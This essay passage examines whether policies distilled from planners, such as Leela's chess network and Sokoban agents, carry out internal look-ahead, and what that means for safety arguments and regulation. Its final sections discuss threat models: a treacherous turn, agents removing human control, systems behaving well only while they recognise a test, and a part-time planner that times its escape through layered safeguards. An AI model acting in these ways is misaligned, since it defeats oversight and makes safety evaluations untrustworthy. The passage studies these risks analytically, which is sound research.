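The chess tournament results are similar. Trying every legal move instead of trusting the network's probabilities takes about 20 times as much computation and adds 92 points for the new Leela network and 72 for the old one. Switching from the old network to the new one adds about three times as many points and reduces the computation per move. Making a network bigger is less efficient, because the larger network has to run at every decision. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network is 255 points stronger than their smallest but needs 30 times the computation per move.

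How much search a given amount of training can replace depends on the position. A network can learn what many positions have in common. It has more trouble when the right move depends on one long, exact sequence unlike anything in its training data, and search may then find the move with much less computation than training would need.

### Naming the planner and its budget

A safety claim that rests on the policy being weaker than the planner has to name the planner, the network inside it and the number of simulations or seconds it gets. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was a poor substitute for AlphaGo Zero with 5 seconds of search per move, which was far stronger. But it was a fair substitute for AlphaGo Fan, which also used search, ran on 176 graphics processors and had beaten a European champion. The raw network was only 89 Elo points behind AlphaGo Fan and should have won about 37% of their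 games.

A large gap between planner and policy is also less reassuring if the policy is still strong enough to do harm. A policy can lose nearly every game to a superhuman planner and still play better than most people. A test for dangerous abilities would have to include the long, exact sequences where the policy's results differ most from its average.

Such a test also has to run the policy the way people will use it. In a tournament among programs, Sandmann and colleagues rated Leela's policy network at 2268 when it always played its most probable move. When the same network, with the same weights, sampled moves according to its probabilities, its rating was 1367. The 901-point difference is approximate because the ratings come from separate sets of games. An evaluation that samples moves could badly underestimate a system that later always plays its most probable move.

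## Does the distilled network plan inside?

Leela's policy network plays strong chess without an external search, and there are two rough explanations. It may have learned a vast number of shortcuts, such as "a knight that attacks two pieces at once is usually well placed", each of which depends only on the current position. Or it may use look-ahead, a computation in which representations of future moves affect the present choice. Playing strength doesn't show which explanation is right, because enough good shortcuts would also win games. Researchers therefore study the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.

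Studies of whether a network plans internally mostly use three methods. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from a slightly different input and measures how much the output changes. Ablation sets a component's contribution to zero to test whether the output depends on it. Probing trains a small separate model to predict something, such as a future move, from the activations. A successful probe only shows that the information is present, so showing that the network uses it requires patching or ablation.

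### Future moves in Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It is a distilled policy because it learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. The network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. To score a move, it uses the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves on the squares those moves involve.

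The researchers needed positions where shortcuts would probably fail. From 900,000 puzzles on Lichess, they removed every puzzle in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any move the player had to find. Of the rest, they kept only those in which the large network gave each of those moves at least 50% probability and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

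In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the rook doesn't go there until White's next turn. To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed one piece on the board so that the knight move no longer worked. They ran the network on the changed position, then copied the activations of a single square into a run on the original position. They chose changes that altered the large network's preferred move but hardly affected the tiny network, because a simple shortcut would probably miss such changes.

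They measured the effect as a drop in the log odds of the correct move, where

log odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

and p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the changed square and the landing square of the immediate move. Its average effect was 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison, because it picks the largest of about 61 effects every time.

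The important square is the one with the changed piece in the early layers, the follow-up's landing square in the middle layers, and the immediate move's landing square in the last layers. Jenner and colleagues traced part of this shift to one attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12). An attention head passes information between squares using a table of weights with an entry for every pair. One entry in L12H12, out of about 1.5 million in the whole network, passes information from the follow-up's landing square to the immediate move's landing square. Setting that entry to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

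Dozens of other heads connect squares in the way that knights, bishops or rooks move. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making the follow-up move from passing on information from its landing square, except to the square the piece would come from. In the example, the network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but those heads could no longer pass on what the rook attacks from there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect. Of all their experiments, this one comes closest to showing that the consequences of a future move influence the present one.

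Finally, they trained a probe that starts from the landing square of the immediate move and predicts where the follow-up move will land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Such accuracy is possible because each puzzle has a single best line and an almost forced reply.

The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the final puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture the piece there. Most of the effects are weaker in the other puzzles, where the single entry in L12H12 matters less than the rest of the head. The best-understood pathway may therefore be partly specialised for sacrifices.

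### How far ahead and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed the same network's look-ahead further into the future and found traces of moves up to the seventh in a line. The count includes both sides, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The probe's accuracy for that move was low, though still higher than on a random network.

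The effect of a later move depends on the pattern of squares. It is strong when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else, and weak when the player's next move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The same rule seems to hold at the start of a line and several moves into it, so the network may be reusing one mechanism at different distances. The head L12H12 has more influence in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 has more influence in lines that don't.

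Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal moves, each of which the network would choose about half the time. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's opening move. We would expect this if the two lines compete, so that damaging one makes the other look better. But Cruz chose puzzles with exactly two good lines, so the result falls far short of showing a search over hundreds of continuations.

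There is less evidence that the network computes the opponent's moves. Probes can predict them, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect unless the player also moved to the same square. An ordinary chess search scores a move by the result after the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Another possibility is that the network's look-ahead mostly covers the sequence of the player's own moves.

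Cruz concedes that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might store a typical sacrifice and its follow-up as one familiar unit, and the follow-up's square would then affect its choice even if it never calculated what happens there. The experiment with the piece-movement heads counts against the simplest version of this idea, because the network's choice also depended on what the piece could do after it arrived. The experiment doesn't rule out that the network stores a large collection of combinations that share some parts.

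### Forgotten puzzles

A network can represent the right continuation and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found this by reading out a policy at every layer of the same Leela network. Their method, called the logit lens, skips all later layers and sends the current activations straight to the output stage. The policies generally play better at later layers, and the next-to-last layer is about 600 Elo points weaker than the complete network. But in the 8,648 puzzles that Leela fails without search and almost always solves with it, a middle layer ranks the winning move first and the final output ranks a different move above it.

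Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They selected the puzzles with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and compared them with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. Almost half the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

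Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern of look-ahead. The landing square of the follow-up move still had an unusually large influence. Probes predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Setting the single entry in L12H12 to zero still lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing that entry cut the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even that small initial probability depended on look-ahead.

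The timing makes luck an unlikely explanation for most of the forgotten puzzles, even though one of so many layers will sometimes favour the right move by chance. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the right move was still on top after the last attention stage, and the network lost it only in the feed-forward stage that follows, the last step before the output. It is harder to show that look-ahead put the move on top. Among the puzzles in which patching detected look-ahead and the next-to-last layer favoured the right move, Sandmann and colleagues found that removing the L12H12 entry displaced the move from the top in 29.9%. Other pathways may play the same role in the rest, but this test doesn't show it.

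### Caution in the last layers

Because so many of the lost moves are sacrifices, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for caution. They call it a "safety prior", meaning a preference for things like a well-protected king, which has nothing to do with AI safety. To measure it, they took features of a position c from Stockfish 8, an older engine with hand-written scoring rules, and calculated how much each layer's policy would change them on average:

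Δc = Σₘ π(m) [ c(position after m) − c(position now) ]

If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 40, the average change is 14 − 12 = +2, a slight preference for safety. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opposing king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

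This shift could be a side effect of something else, so the researchers tried to reverse it. They used positions from ordinary play to calculate which direction in the activations strengthens the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations in the next-to-last layer the opposite way. They chose the strength of the push on a general set of 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the forgotten puzzles, leaving out the few that appeared in both sets. The network now solved 71.7% of the remaining forgotten puzzles.

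On the general set, the same change raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%, far more than random directions did. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, so caution evidently prevents some mistakes too. Puzzles are also a biased test of caution, because the winning move is so often a sacrifice. With the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering must therefore do more than recover lost answers, which makes the 71.7% a less direct measure of how many answers caution had suppressed. Sandmann and colleagues don't claim to know exactly how the network implements the preference.

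### Was the training target to blame?

Leela's policy is trained to match a search's visits, not to solve puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's self-play search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, but the network gave that move a median probability of only 15.9%. This suggests that the network's wrong answers were not faithful copies of a cautious search.

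If these positions had been in the training data, training would have pushed the network strongly towards the solution. The last layer instead moves the policy away from it. On forgotten puzzles, this layer raises the cross-entropy between the policy and the search's visit shares from 1.72 to 2.22 nats, while on solved puzzles it lowers the same loss from 1.03 to 0.52. The failure therefore comes from the network rather than its training target, because the output is worse on the loss that training minimised.

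Training minimises the average loss over positions from self-play games. A cautious adjustment that helps in most of those positions can therefore survive even if it hurts in a few unusual ones, and the puzzle positions most likely never came up in training. The 93.1% is a reconstruction, because the network actually learned from a search guided by an earlier network. But the margin is large enough that a somewhat weaker teacher would probably have favoured the same moves.

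Searching during play can correct the problem, but it takes extra computation. Sandmann and colleagues gave the engine different search budgets and counted how often it played the right first move in the forgotten puzzles. They did this once with the full network's policy and once with the policy from its next-to-last layer.

| Search budget (nodes) | Complete network | Next-to-last layer's policy |
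|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real search) | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The complete network starts at zero because of how Sandmann and colleagues chose the puzzles. Without search, the next-to-last layer gets only 76.7% of the solved puzzles right, so it isn't a better policy overall.

In these positions, the distilled policy is more cautious than the search that would have taught it, which supports the view that a policy can lose some of a planner's inventiveness. But this offers little reassurance about safety, because the network often still represents the bold move, and a small search or a small change to the activations can recover it.

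### Planning without a planning teacher

Leela learned from a search, so it can't show whether a network needs a planning teacher to develop look-ahead. Experiments with Sokoban help answer that question. In this puzzle game, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network for this game. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next move. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for every step and rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level. Although it had no search to imitate, Guez and colleagues argued that it planned, because it learned from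 relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and solved more levels when it had extra computing time.

Good shortcuts might also explain such behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a DRC network they had trained in a similar way. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the plans influence its actions.

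Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the picture of the level. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes changed when the obvious route turned out to be blocked. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers.

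To test whether the routes affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long way to do the same job. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never goes here" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts. When the choice was between two routes for a box, it pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81% of attempts. Patterns from random probes succeeded in about a third of attempts or fewer.

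Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder levels. A probe predicted the direction of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent often walked in circles, especially at the start of a level, and its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times. A network trained with a smaller penalty for doing nothing stood still for part of the time it would have spent circling. This suggests that circling helps by allowing more computation before an irreversible push. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%.

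Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then explained much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network's internal state has 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them store parts of planned routes. A high number for a square in a "push right" channel means that a box will go right when it reaches that square. Erasing what the 59 route channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

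The routes develop in a few steps:

1. The network marks short pieces of route next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Its weights extend each piece square by square in the same direction, or around a corner if the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

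Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the last step on a level where a box could go either right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes were active at first, but within a few steps only one was. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

These experiments show that a network can develop internal planning from rewards alone, so removing search from training doesn't guarantee a policy without planning. The experiments don't show what training on a search's choices adds, because Leela and the Sokoban networks differ in game, design and training. A fair test would train two copies of the same network on the same game, one on a search's choices and one on rewards alone, and compare their internal look-ahead.

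### How close is this to search?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several candidate plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They found strong evidence of a plan in the network, but concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and the network's use of extra time didn't match the amount of work a standard search algorithm needed on the same levels.

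Bush and colleagues disagree, since they saw the network drop bad routes for better ones and compared the process to a search from both ends. The mechanism Taufeeque and colleagues described in the 2025 paper may explain how both groups could be partly right. Pieces of route compete on individual squares, so a probe for each complete plan's total score might find nothing, even though the network generates alternatives and eliminates some of them.

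The network also scores routes differently from an ordinary planner. Training penalised every step, yet the strength of a route in the network doesn't reflect its length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the other routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes. They liken the route strengths to a learned value function and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself pursues goals by internal reasoning. Even on their account, the preference for short routes comes from how the plan grows, not from an explicit goal.

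For Leela, the evidence of search is weaker still. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle and say they did not look for comparisons between lines. Cruz found signs of competition between two lines. None of these studies found a general procedure that lists many candidate moves, follows each to its consequences and scores the results against a goal. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head rated the position after the right move above the one after the move the policy chose. But making that comparison requires playing each move on a board and running the network again on the resulting position. The result shows that the policy head doesn't act on such a comparison in a single run.

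The studies also don't show that Leela looks ahead in every position. Jenner and colleagues kept only about 2.5% of the puzzles they started with, the ones where they expected look-ahead to be most likely. They make no claim about quiet positions, where even human players often rely on general judgement. The 2.5% isn't an estimate of how often the network looks ahead, because most of the discarded puzzles were too easy.

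### How much search fits into one pass?

Search inside a policy like Leela's is likely to be limited by the network's depth. One pass through the network has 15 layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. In Monte Carlo tree search, the results of earlier simulations determine where later ones go, so much of the work has to happen in sequence. In the forgotten puzzles, the self-play search stopped after a median of 861 visits. If every visit needed its own pass, that would take about 13,000 layers of computation, so the network can't carry out the same procedure in 15.

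Some of the evidence fits this view. Cruz's probes became less accurate with every additional move, and Leela's success at forced checkmates falls as the mates get longer. L12H12 passes on information about the follow-up when only a few layers remain to use it. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier evidence that networks of this general type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which would point to a collection of shortcuts rather than a long calculation.

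None of this gives a simple limit such as one move per layer. A layer processes all 64 squares at once and can work on several lines in parallel, as the Sokoban network does with its routes. A network may also recognise a familiar sequence as a unit, so that four moves take no more layers than one. Longer mates are also harder for any player who sometimes makes mistakes, so the decline in Leela's results may have causes other than depth.

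The limit is also much looser for a network that keeps its internal state. The Sokoban network has only nine layers of sequential computation per move, fewer than Leela, but it continues working on the same plan during the next move. Although it was trained on 10-by-10 levels, Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 one by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which lacks this kind of memory. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study found a plan that affects behaviour in a ResNet too, although most of the study's other findings did not carry over to it. Memory therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for a plan, but it allows the network to keep improving one.

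A claim that a policy can't plan far ahead should specify how many layers run before each decision and what the network keeps for the next one. Leela's network can receive earlier board positions as input, but not its own earlier activations, so it has to work out its continuation from scratch at every move.

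## Can a policy pursue outcomes without searching?

A shallow policy network has little room for search. Whether it can still be dangerous in the way a planner is depends on what "consequentialist" means, because people use the word for two different things. Consequentialist computation means scoring possible actions by their predicted outcomes and taking the best one. Consequentialist behaviour, the sense used so far, means reliably bringing about certain outcomes by whatever method. A good planner has both, so the difference hardly matters when people discuss planners. Distillation copies a planner's choices but not its calculations, so it could produce the behaviour without the computation.

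### Four test cases

| System | Consequentialist computation? | Consequentialist behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table filled in by a planner | No | Yes, in every situation it lists |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, for the temperature of one room |
| Distilled chess network | Partly, depending on the design | Yes, in most chess positions |
| Planner with a poor model | Yes | Only where the model's errors don't matter |

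A system can behave like a consequentialist without searching when it acts. Noughts and crosses, for example, has only a few thousand positions, so a program can search each one to the end of the game and record the best move in a table. The search can then be deleted, and a player that only looks up moves in the table will never lose. If the original planner had exploited a flaw in the scoring rule, a player using the table would exploit it too.

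The table also contains no objective. A planner rewarded for winning and one rewarded for making the other side lose would produce identical tables, so nobody could tell from the moves which planner had produced a given table.

We can learn little about how real networks work from the lookup table. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody can store a move for each. The largest network from Ruoss and colleagues has only about one parameter for every 57 scores it learned from. It can't have memorised all the scores separately, so some more general computation must produce much of its play. The lookup table doesn't help us identify that computation.

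A thermostat is at the other extreme of size. It turns the heating on when the room falls below 19°C and off when it rises above 21°C, which keeps the room comfortable on mild and freezing nights, and even when someone leaves a window open. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* points out that real thermostats represent their target temperature explicitly, but that similar devices could work without doing so. Either way, the thermostat predicts nothing. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the heating stays off while the room freezes. The thermostat's behaviour is consequentialist only over a certain range of conditions, and a claim that a distilled policy is consequentialist should also state the range over which it holds.

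Chess networks are harder to classify. The program from Ruoss and colleagues plays the move with the highest predicted score, which fits the description of consequentialist computation almost word for word, even if the network makes its predictions by recognising familiar patterns. Leela's policy network produces all its move probabilities in one pass and does not compare predicted scores at the end, though it sometimes represents future moves along the way. The two kinds of player might choose the same move in nearly every position, so it would be strange to call only one of them dangerous because its last step is to pick the highest score.

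Researchers define planning differently. Bush and colleagues count any method of predicting the consequences of future actions, even without an explicit model. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which introduced the DRC network, asked whether a definition should exclude an agent that acts so much like a planner. Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) found that model-free agents in a foraging game developed implicit planning, which was detectable only with analysis tools borrowed from neuroscience.

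The planner with a poor model has the opposite problem. Suppose the driver's old map shows a bridge that the council has since demolished. She adds up the routes correctly but sets off for a bridge that isn't there. Demski treats success inside the model and success in the world as separate, since a search can do only as well as its model. The driver can plan again when she reaches the river, as the robot planner of Byravan and colleagues did at every step, and frequent replanning makes up for some of the model's errors.

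### The inheritance argument

Someone who worries about planners might extend the worry to distilled policies like this:

1. A planner causes harm through the actions it chooses.
2. A policy distilled from the planner chooses the same actions.
3. Therefore the policy causes the same harm.

For a complete lookup table, the argument works. For a real network, either premise can fail.

The first premise can fail in at least two ways that make the policy worse than the planner it imitates. First, people respond to the calculation behind a system's actions, if they can read it, as well as to the actions themselves. Without a search tree to read, an engineer can't stop a delivery van before it turns into the ambulance entrance, so the policy may do more harm than the planner did. Second, the policy is cheaper to run, so a company that could afford the planner in one van might put the policy in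 a thousand.

The second premise is almost never exactly true, and some simple mathematics shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose the planner and the policy start from the same situation. Let ε be the chance that the policy would choose differently at a given decision, averaged over the situations the planner gets into. The chance that they part ways at least once in T decisions is then at most Tε. As long as they agree, they have the same effects, so

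|P(harm with the policy) − P(harm with the planner)| ≤ Tε

With a disagreement rate of 0.1% and 50 decisions, the policy's probability of causing harm differs from the planner's by at most 5 percentage points, so the policy can't be much more dangerous than the planner or much safer. With a rate of 2%, the limit is 100 percentage points, which gives no information.

A policy that often chooses different moves from its planner can still have the same effects. The first Hex network from Anthony and colleagues differed from its planner on 47% of moves. At that rate the limit is useless after three moves, but many of those differences did no damage.

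Whether a harmful strategy survives copying therefore depends on how precisely it must be carried out. If one action is enough to cause the harm, an imprecise copy will probably cause it too. If the strategy requires 20 exact actions in a row, a policy that gets each one right 95% of the time will complete it only about 36% of the time. That estimate assumes the policy can't recover from an error. A policy that corrects for deviations, as a thermostat does after someone opens a window, may succeed nearly as often as the planner.

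The premise is weakest outside the training situations. In an unfamiliar situation, a planner uses its model to work out a new answer, while a policy generalises from its training examples. Two networks could match the planner on every training example and still act differently from each other in an unfamiliar situation. The ε in the formula has to be the rate in the situations where people will use the policy, and a low rate on training data doesn't guarantee a low rate there.

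A policy that copies its planner poorly may still be unsafe. In situations unlike its training examples, it might do nothing useful or do something harmful that the planner would have avoided. It might also reach the planner's harmful outcome by a different route. To find out what the policy does, researchers have to test it directly in situations like those it will meet.

### Staying close to the data

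Some alignment researchers turn the weakness of the second premise into an argument for safety. They call planning direct optimization, because the system looks for the best action when it meets the situation. In the notation used earlier, it chooses

a = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

and does the work again for every new state s. Amortized optimization does the work during training. It looks for the network weights

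θ* = argmin_θ Σₛ L(t(s), π_θ(s))

where t(s) is the target for a training situation s, such as a search's visit shares, and L is a loss such as cross-entropy. When it acts, the system only evaluates the finished network. The score Q influenced the targets, but nothing consults it afterwards.

With more computation, a direct optimizer gets better at finding high-scoring actions, even ones very unlike its earlier behaviour, while an amortized optimizer gets better at matching its examples. If those examples contain almost nothing unsafe, a closer match makes the system safer, and the main danger is that it generalises wrongly. An amortized optimizer also needs a great deal of data. A chess search can play superbly with only the rules and enough computing time, while a network has to train on millions of games. Supporters of this view conclude that amortized optimizers are less likely to make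 sudden jumps in ability and are probably much safer overall.

The argument is more convincing for a network trained on ordinary human behaviour than for one trained on a planner's choices, because a planner's data include the strategies nobody foresaw. In the invented game with moves A, B and C, the search gave 70% of its visits to the move that exploited the scoring flaw, so a network that matched the search perfectly would play that move 70% of the time. Developers could try to remove such examples, but that may be as hard as keeping the planner from finding the strategies. It may be harder, because the visit shares don't show why the search visited a move so often.

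Expert iteration poses another difficulty for the claim that a policy stays close to its data, because the data change each round. By the end of training, AlphaZero's network played nothing like its first, random games. The claim applies to a single round of training, or to a finished network that no longer learns, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can change over many rounds.

Supporters also expect the behaviour of amortized systems in unfamiliar situations to be predictable, because a network's average error falls in a regular way as the network and its training data grow. Critics question whether this pattern carries over to such situations, since it comes from tests on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the other situations a system might meet. A larger network may make fewer mistakes outside its training data, but knowing that isn't enough to predict which mistakes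 will remain.

One caveat to the safety argument is that training might create a direct optimizer inside an amortized one, because for some problems the best way to predict a planner's answer may be to solve the problem. People would then underestimate both how well the system generalises and how dangerous it is. Proponents of the safety argument think a powerful search is unlikely to fit into a single pass, though it could form across several. Other researchers reply that nobody knows what kind of network a search requires. The Sokoban experiments do not settle the question, since the researchers disagree about whether the network searches.

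### Does the danger require a search inside?

In an influential definition, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) count a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system" (quoted in Demski's *Selection vs Control*). They call an optimizer a mesa-optimizer if a training process produced it. Their contrasting example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably because people designed it to, but runs no optimization of its own. By this definition, the lookup table for noughts and crosses isn't an optimizer either, even though it never loses.

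One of the definition's authors gave a reason for concentrating on search in a reply to Demski. A system that searches will still look for an output that scores well on its objective when it receives a very unusual input, but a system that acts without searching seems more likely to stop working altogether. The author had little confidence in this argument, because a system might behave coherently in a wide range of situations without searching. The author also wanted a definition based on behaviour alone, because behaviour does the damage, but the group had not found one that worked.

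Demski thinks the definition is too narrow and distinguishes two kinds of optimization, selection and control. In selection, a process can try any option, see how good it is and try another, and only the final choice counts. Ordinary optimization software and tree search both work like this. In control, a system gets one path through the world, and every action changes what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile is a controller. It may use a simple model to track its target, but it probably steers by a formula rather than by comparing plans.

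Most powerful systems combine selection and control. A chess engine is a controller because it can't take back a move, but it also contains a selection process that compares moves before it commits to one. Selection can also happen earlier, when engineers train a controller in simulation and then let it act alone. A distilled policy is the product of two selection processes, the tree search that chose its training targets and the training that chose its weights. When it plays, it is certainly a controller, and any further selection would have to happen inside the network.

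Demski suspects that things become "agent-like" before they contain an explicit search. Plants, for example, achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings with no apparent explicit target. On this view, a controller could be badly misaligned, but it would be less likely to carry out a treacherous turn, in which a system deliberately behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, because that kind of deception seems to need planning. Demski adds that nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident of this.

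A reply from the standpoint of control engineering disputed the idea that control is a fallback for when search would take too much computation. If a hot tub is at 60°F and should be at 102°F, no pattern of switching the heater on and off will work better than leaving it on until the water is warm. On this view, people search when they haven't worked out the answer, and once they have, they can build a controller that doesn't need to search. Demski answered that search works best when a problem is well understood, as in chess, where the rules are fully known. Distilled chess networks complicate that example, because nobody has found a formula for chess, yet training lets a network use some of what a search discovers without searching itself.

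Other critics think the definition directs attention to the wrong danger. Their example is a simulated lunar lander trained on landing pads that are always red. A pair of flags marks each pad, but the lander learns to steer by colour instead. If there is red ground to the left, it sets its two thrusters to certain strengths, and if the red ground is to the right, it swaps them. On a moon where the pad is blue and a crater is red, it lands skilfully in the crater. The lander applied its rules without comparing plans, and it remained skilful even though it no longer did what its designers wanted. These critics call such failures malign generalisation when the result is so bad that people would have preferred the system not to work at all.

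Defenders of the definition replied that the lander can count as an optimizer whose objective depends on the case it is in. They also doubted that a list of rules could give a system abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. The critics answered that if the "objective" is a long list of cases, it explains no more than the program itself does. Even a pocket calculator could be described as maximising the chance of displaying whatever it displays. The critics also suggested that the rules could call on powerful subroutines, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. That makes the system more capable but weakens the example, because finding a route is a search. The lander shows that harmful generalisation doesn't require search, but leaves open whether a policy without any search could be capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

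The dispute matters to anyone who hopes to find a policy's objective by inspecting its weights. If every dangerous policy contained an explicit objective, a good enough inspection method could look for it. But a policy like the lander might pass such an inspection, because it would have no separate objective to find.

The choice between "searches" and "doesn't search" may also be too crude. One contributor to the debate imagined a prisoner who lives like the others for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour planning an escape. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, a prisoner who merely tries the doors at a random moment gets out with probability

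0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one chance in 100,000. The part-time planner looks for a moment when all five layers will fail together, so the multiplication no longer applies. From the point of view of security, this prisoner resembles one who thinks about nothing but escape.

A policy that looks ahead only in certain situations could resemble the part-time planner. If it did so mainly where it mattered most, measuring how much it looks ahead on average would reveal little about the risk. Chess has no safeguards, so the chess studies don't suggest that Leela's network plans against them, but the part-time planner illustrates why a small amount of search could matter.

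### Classifying policies by origin

If regulators can't tell from a policy's behaviour or weights whether it pursues outcomes, they could ask how developers made it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes forbidding developers from building long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

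In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American policy organisation, Michael Cohen described a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time. The worry is that an agent pursuing a distant goal has a reason to remove anything that might interfere, including human control. Testing may not reveal this, because an agent that recognises that it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test is over.

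A planner with a distant enough goal fits the definition. Whether a policy distilled from that planner also fits depends on how one reads the definition's wording. If "produce plans" and "expects" describe what happens when the system runs, a policy that outputs one action at a time may not fit. It may fit if "designed" refers to what the developers were trying to make, because they trained it to choose what a long-term planner would choose.

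The examples in the interview favour the broader reading. Cohen says the central case in current research is a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon. Many such agents are model-free and run no explicit search, so the absence of search can't be enough to exempt a policy. The distilled policy differs from these agents because it was trained to match a planner and received no reward of its own.

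Cohen also considers systems that imitate people much safer than reinforcement learning agents, because better imitation only makes them more like people. Such a system might need superhuman abilities to predict exactly what a person would write, but its output would advance a goal about as well as the person could. This reasoning doesn't apply to a policy that imitates a superhuman planner, because its performance isn't limited to human level. As its imitation improves, it becomes more like the system that the proposal would forbid. Cohen adds that retraining might unlock hidden abilities even in an imitator of humans, by directing them towards another objective.

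The argument about incentives concerns a system that chooses actions because they serve a distant goal. A policy might repeat the planner's actions without having that goal, which is a reason to treat it more leniently. But some habits could be dangerous even without a goal behind them. Suppose the planner behaves well when a situation looks like a test and differently otherwise. If the training examples contain both kinds of situation, the policy can learn the difference as a rule, much as the lander learned to look for red.

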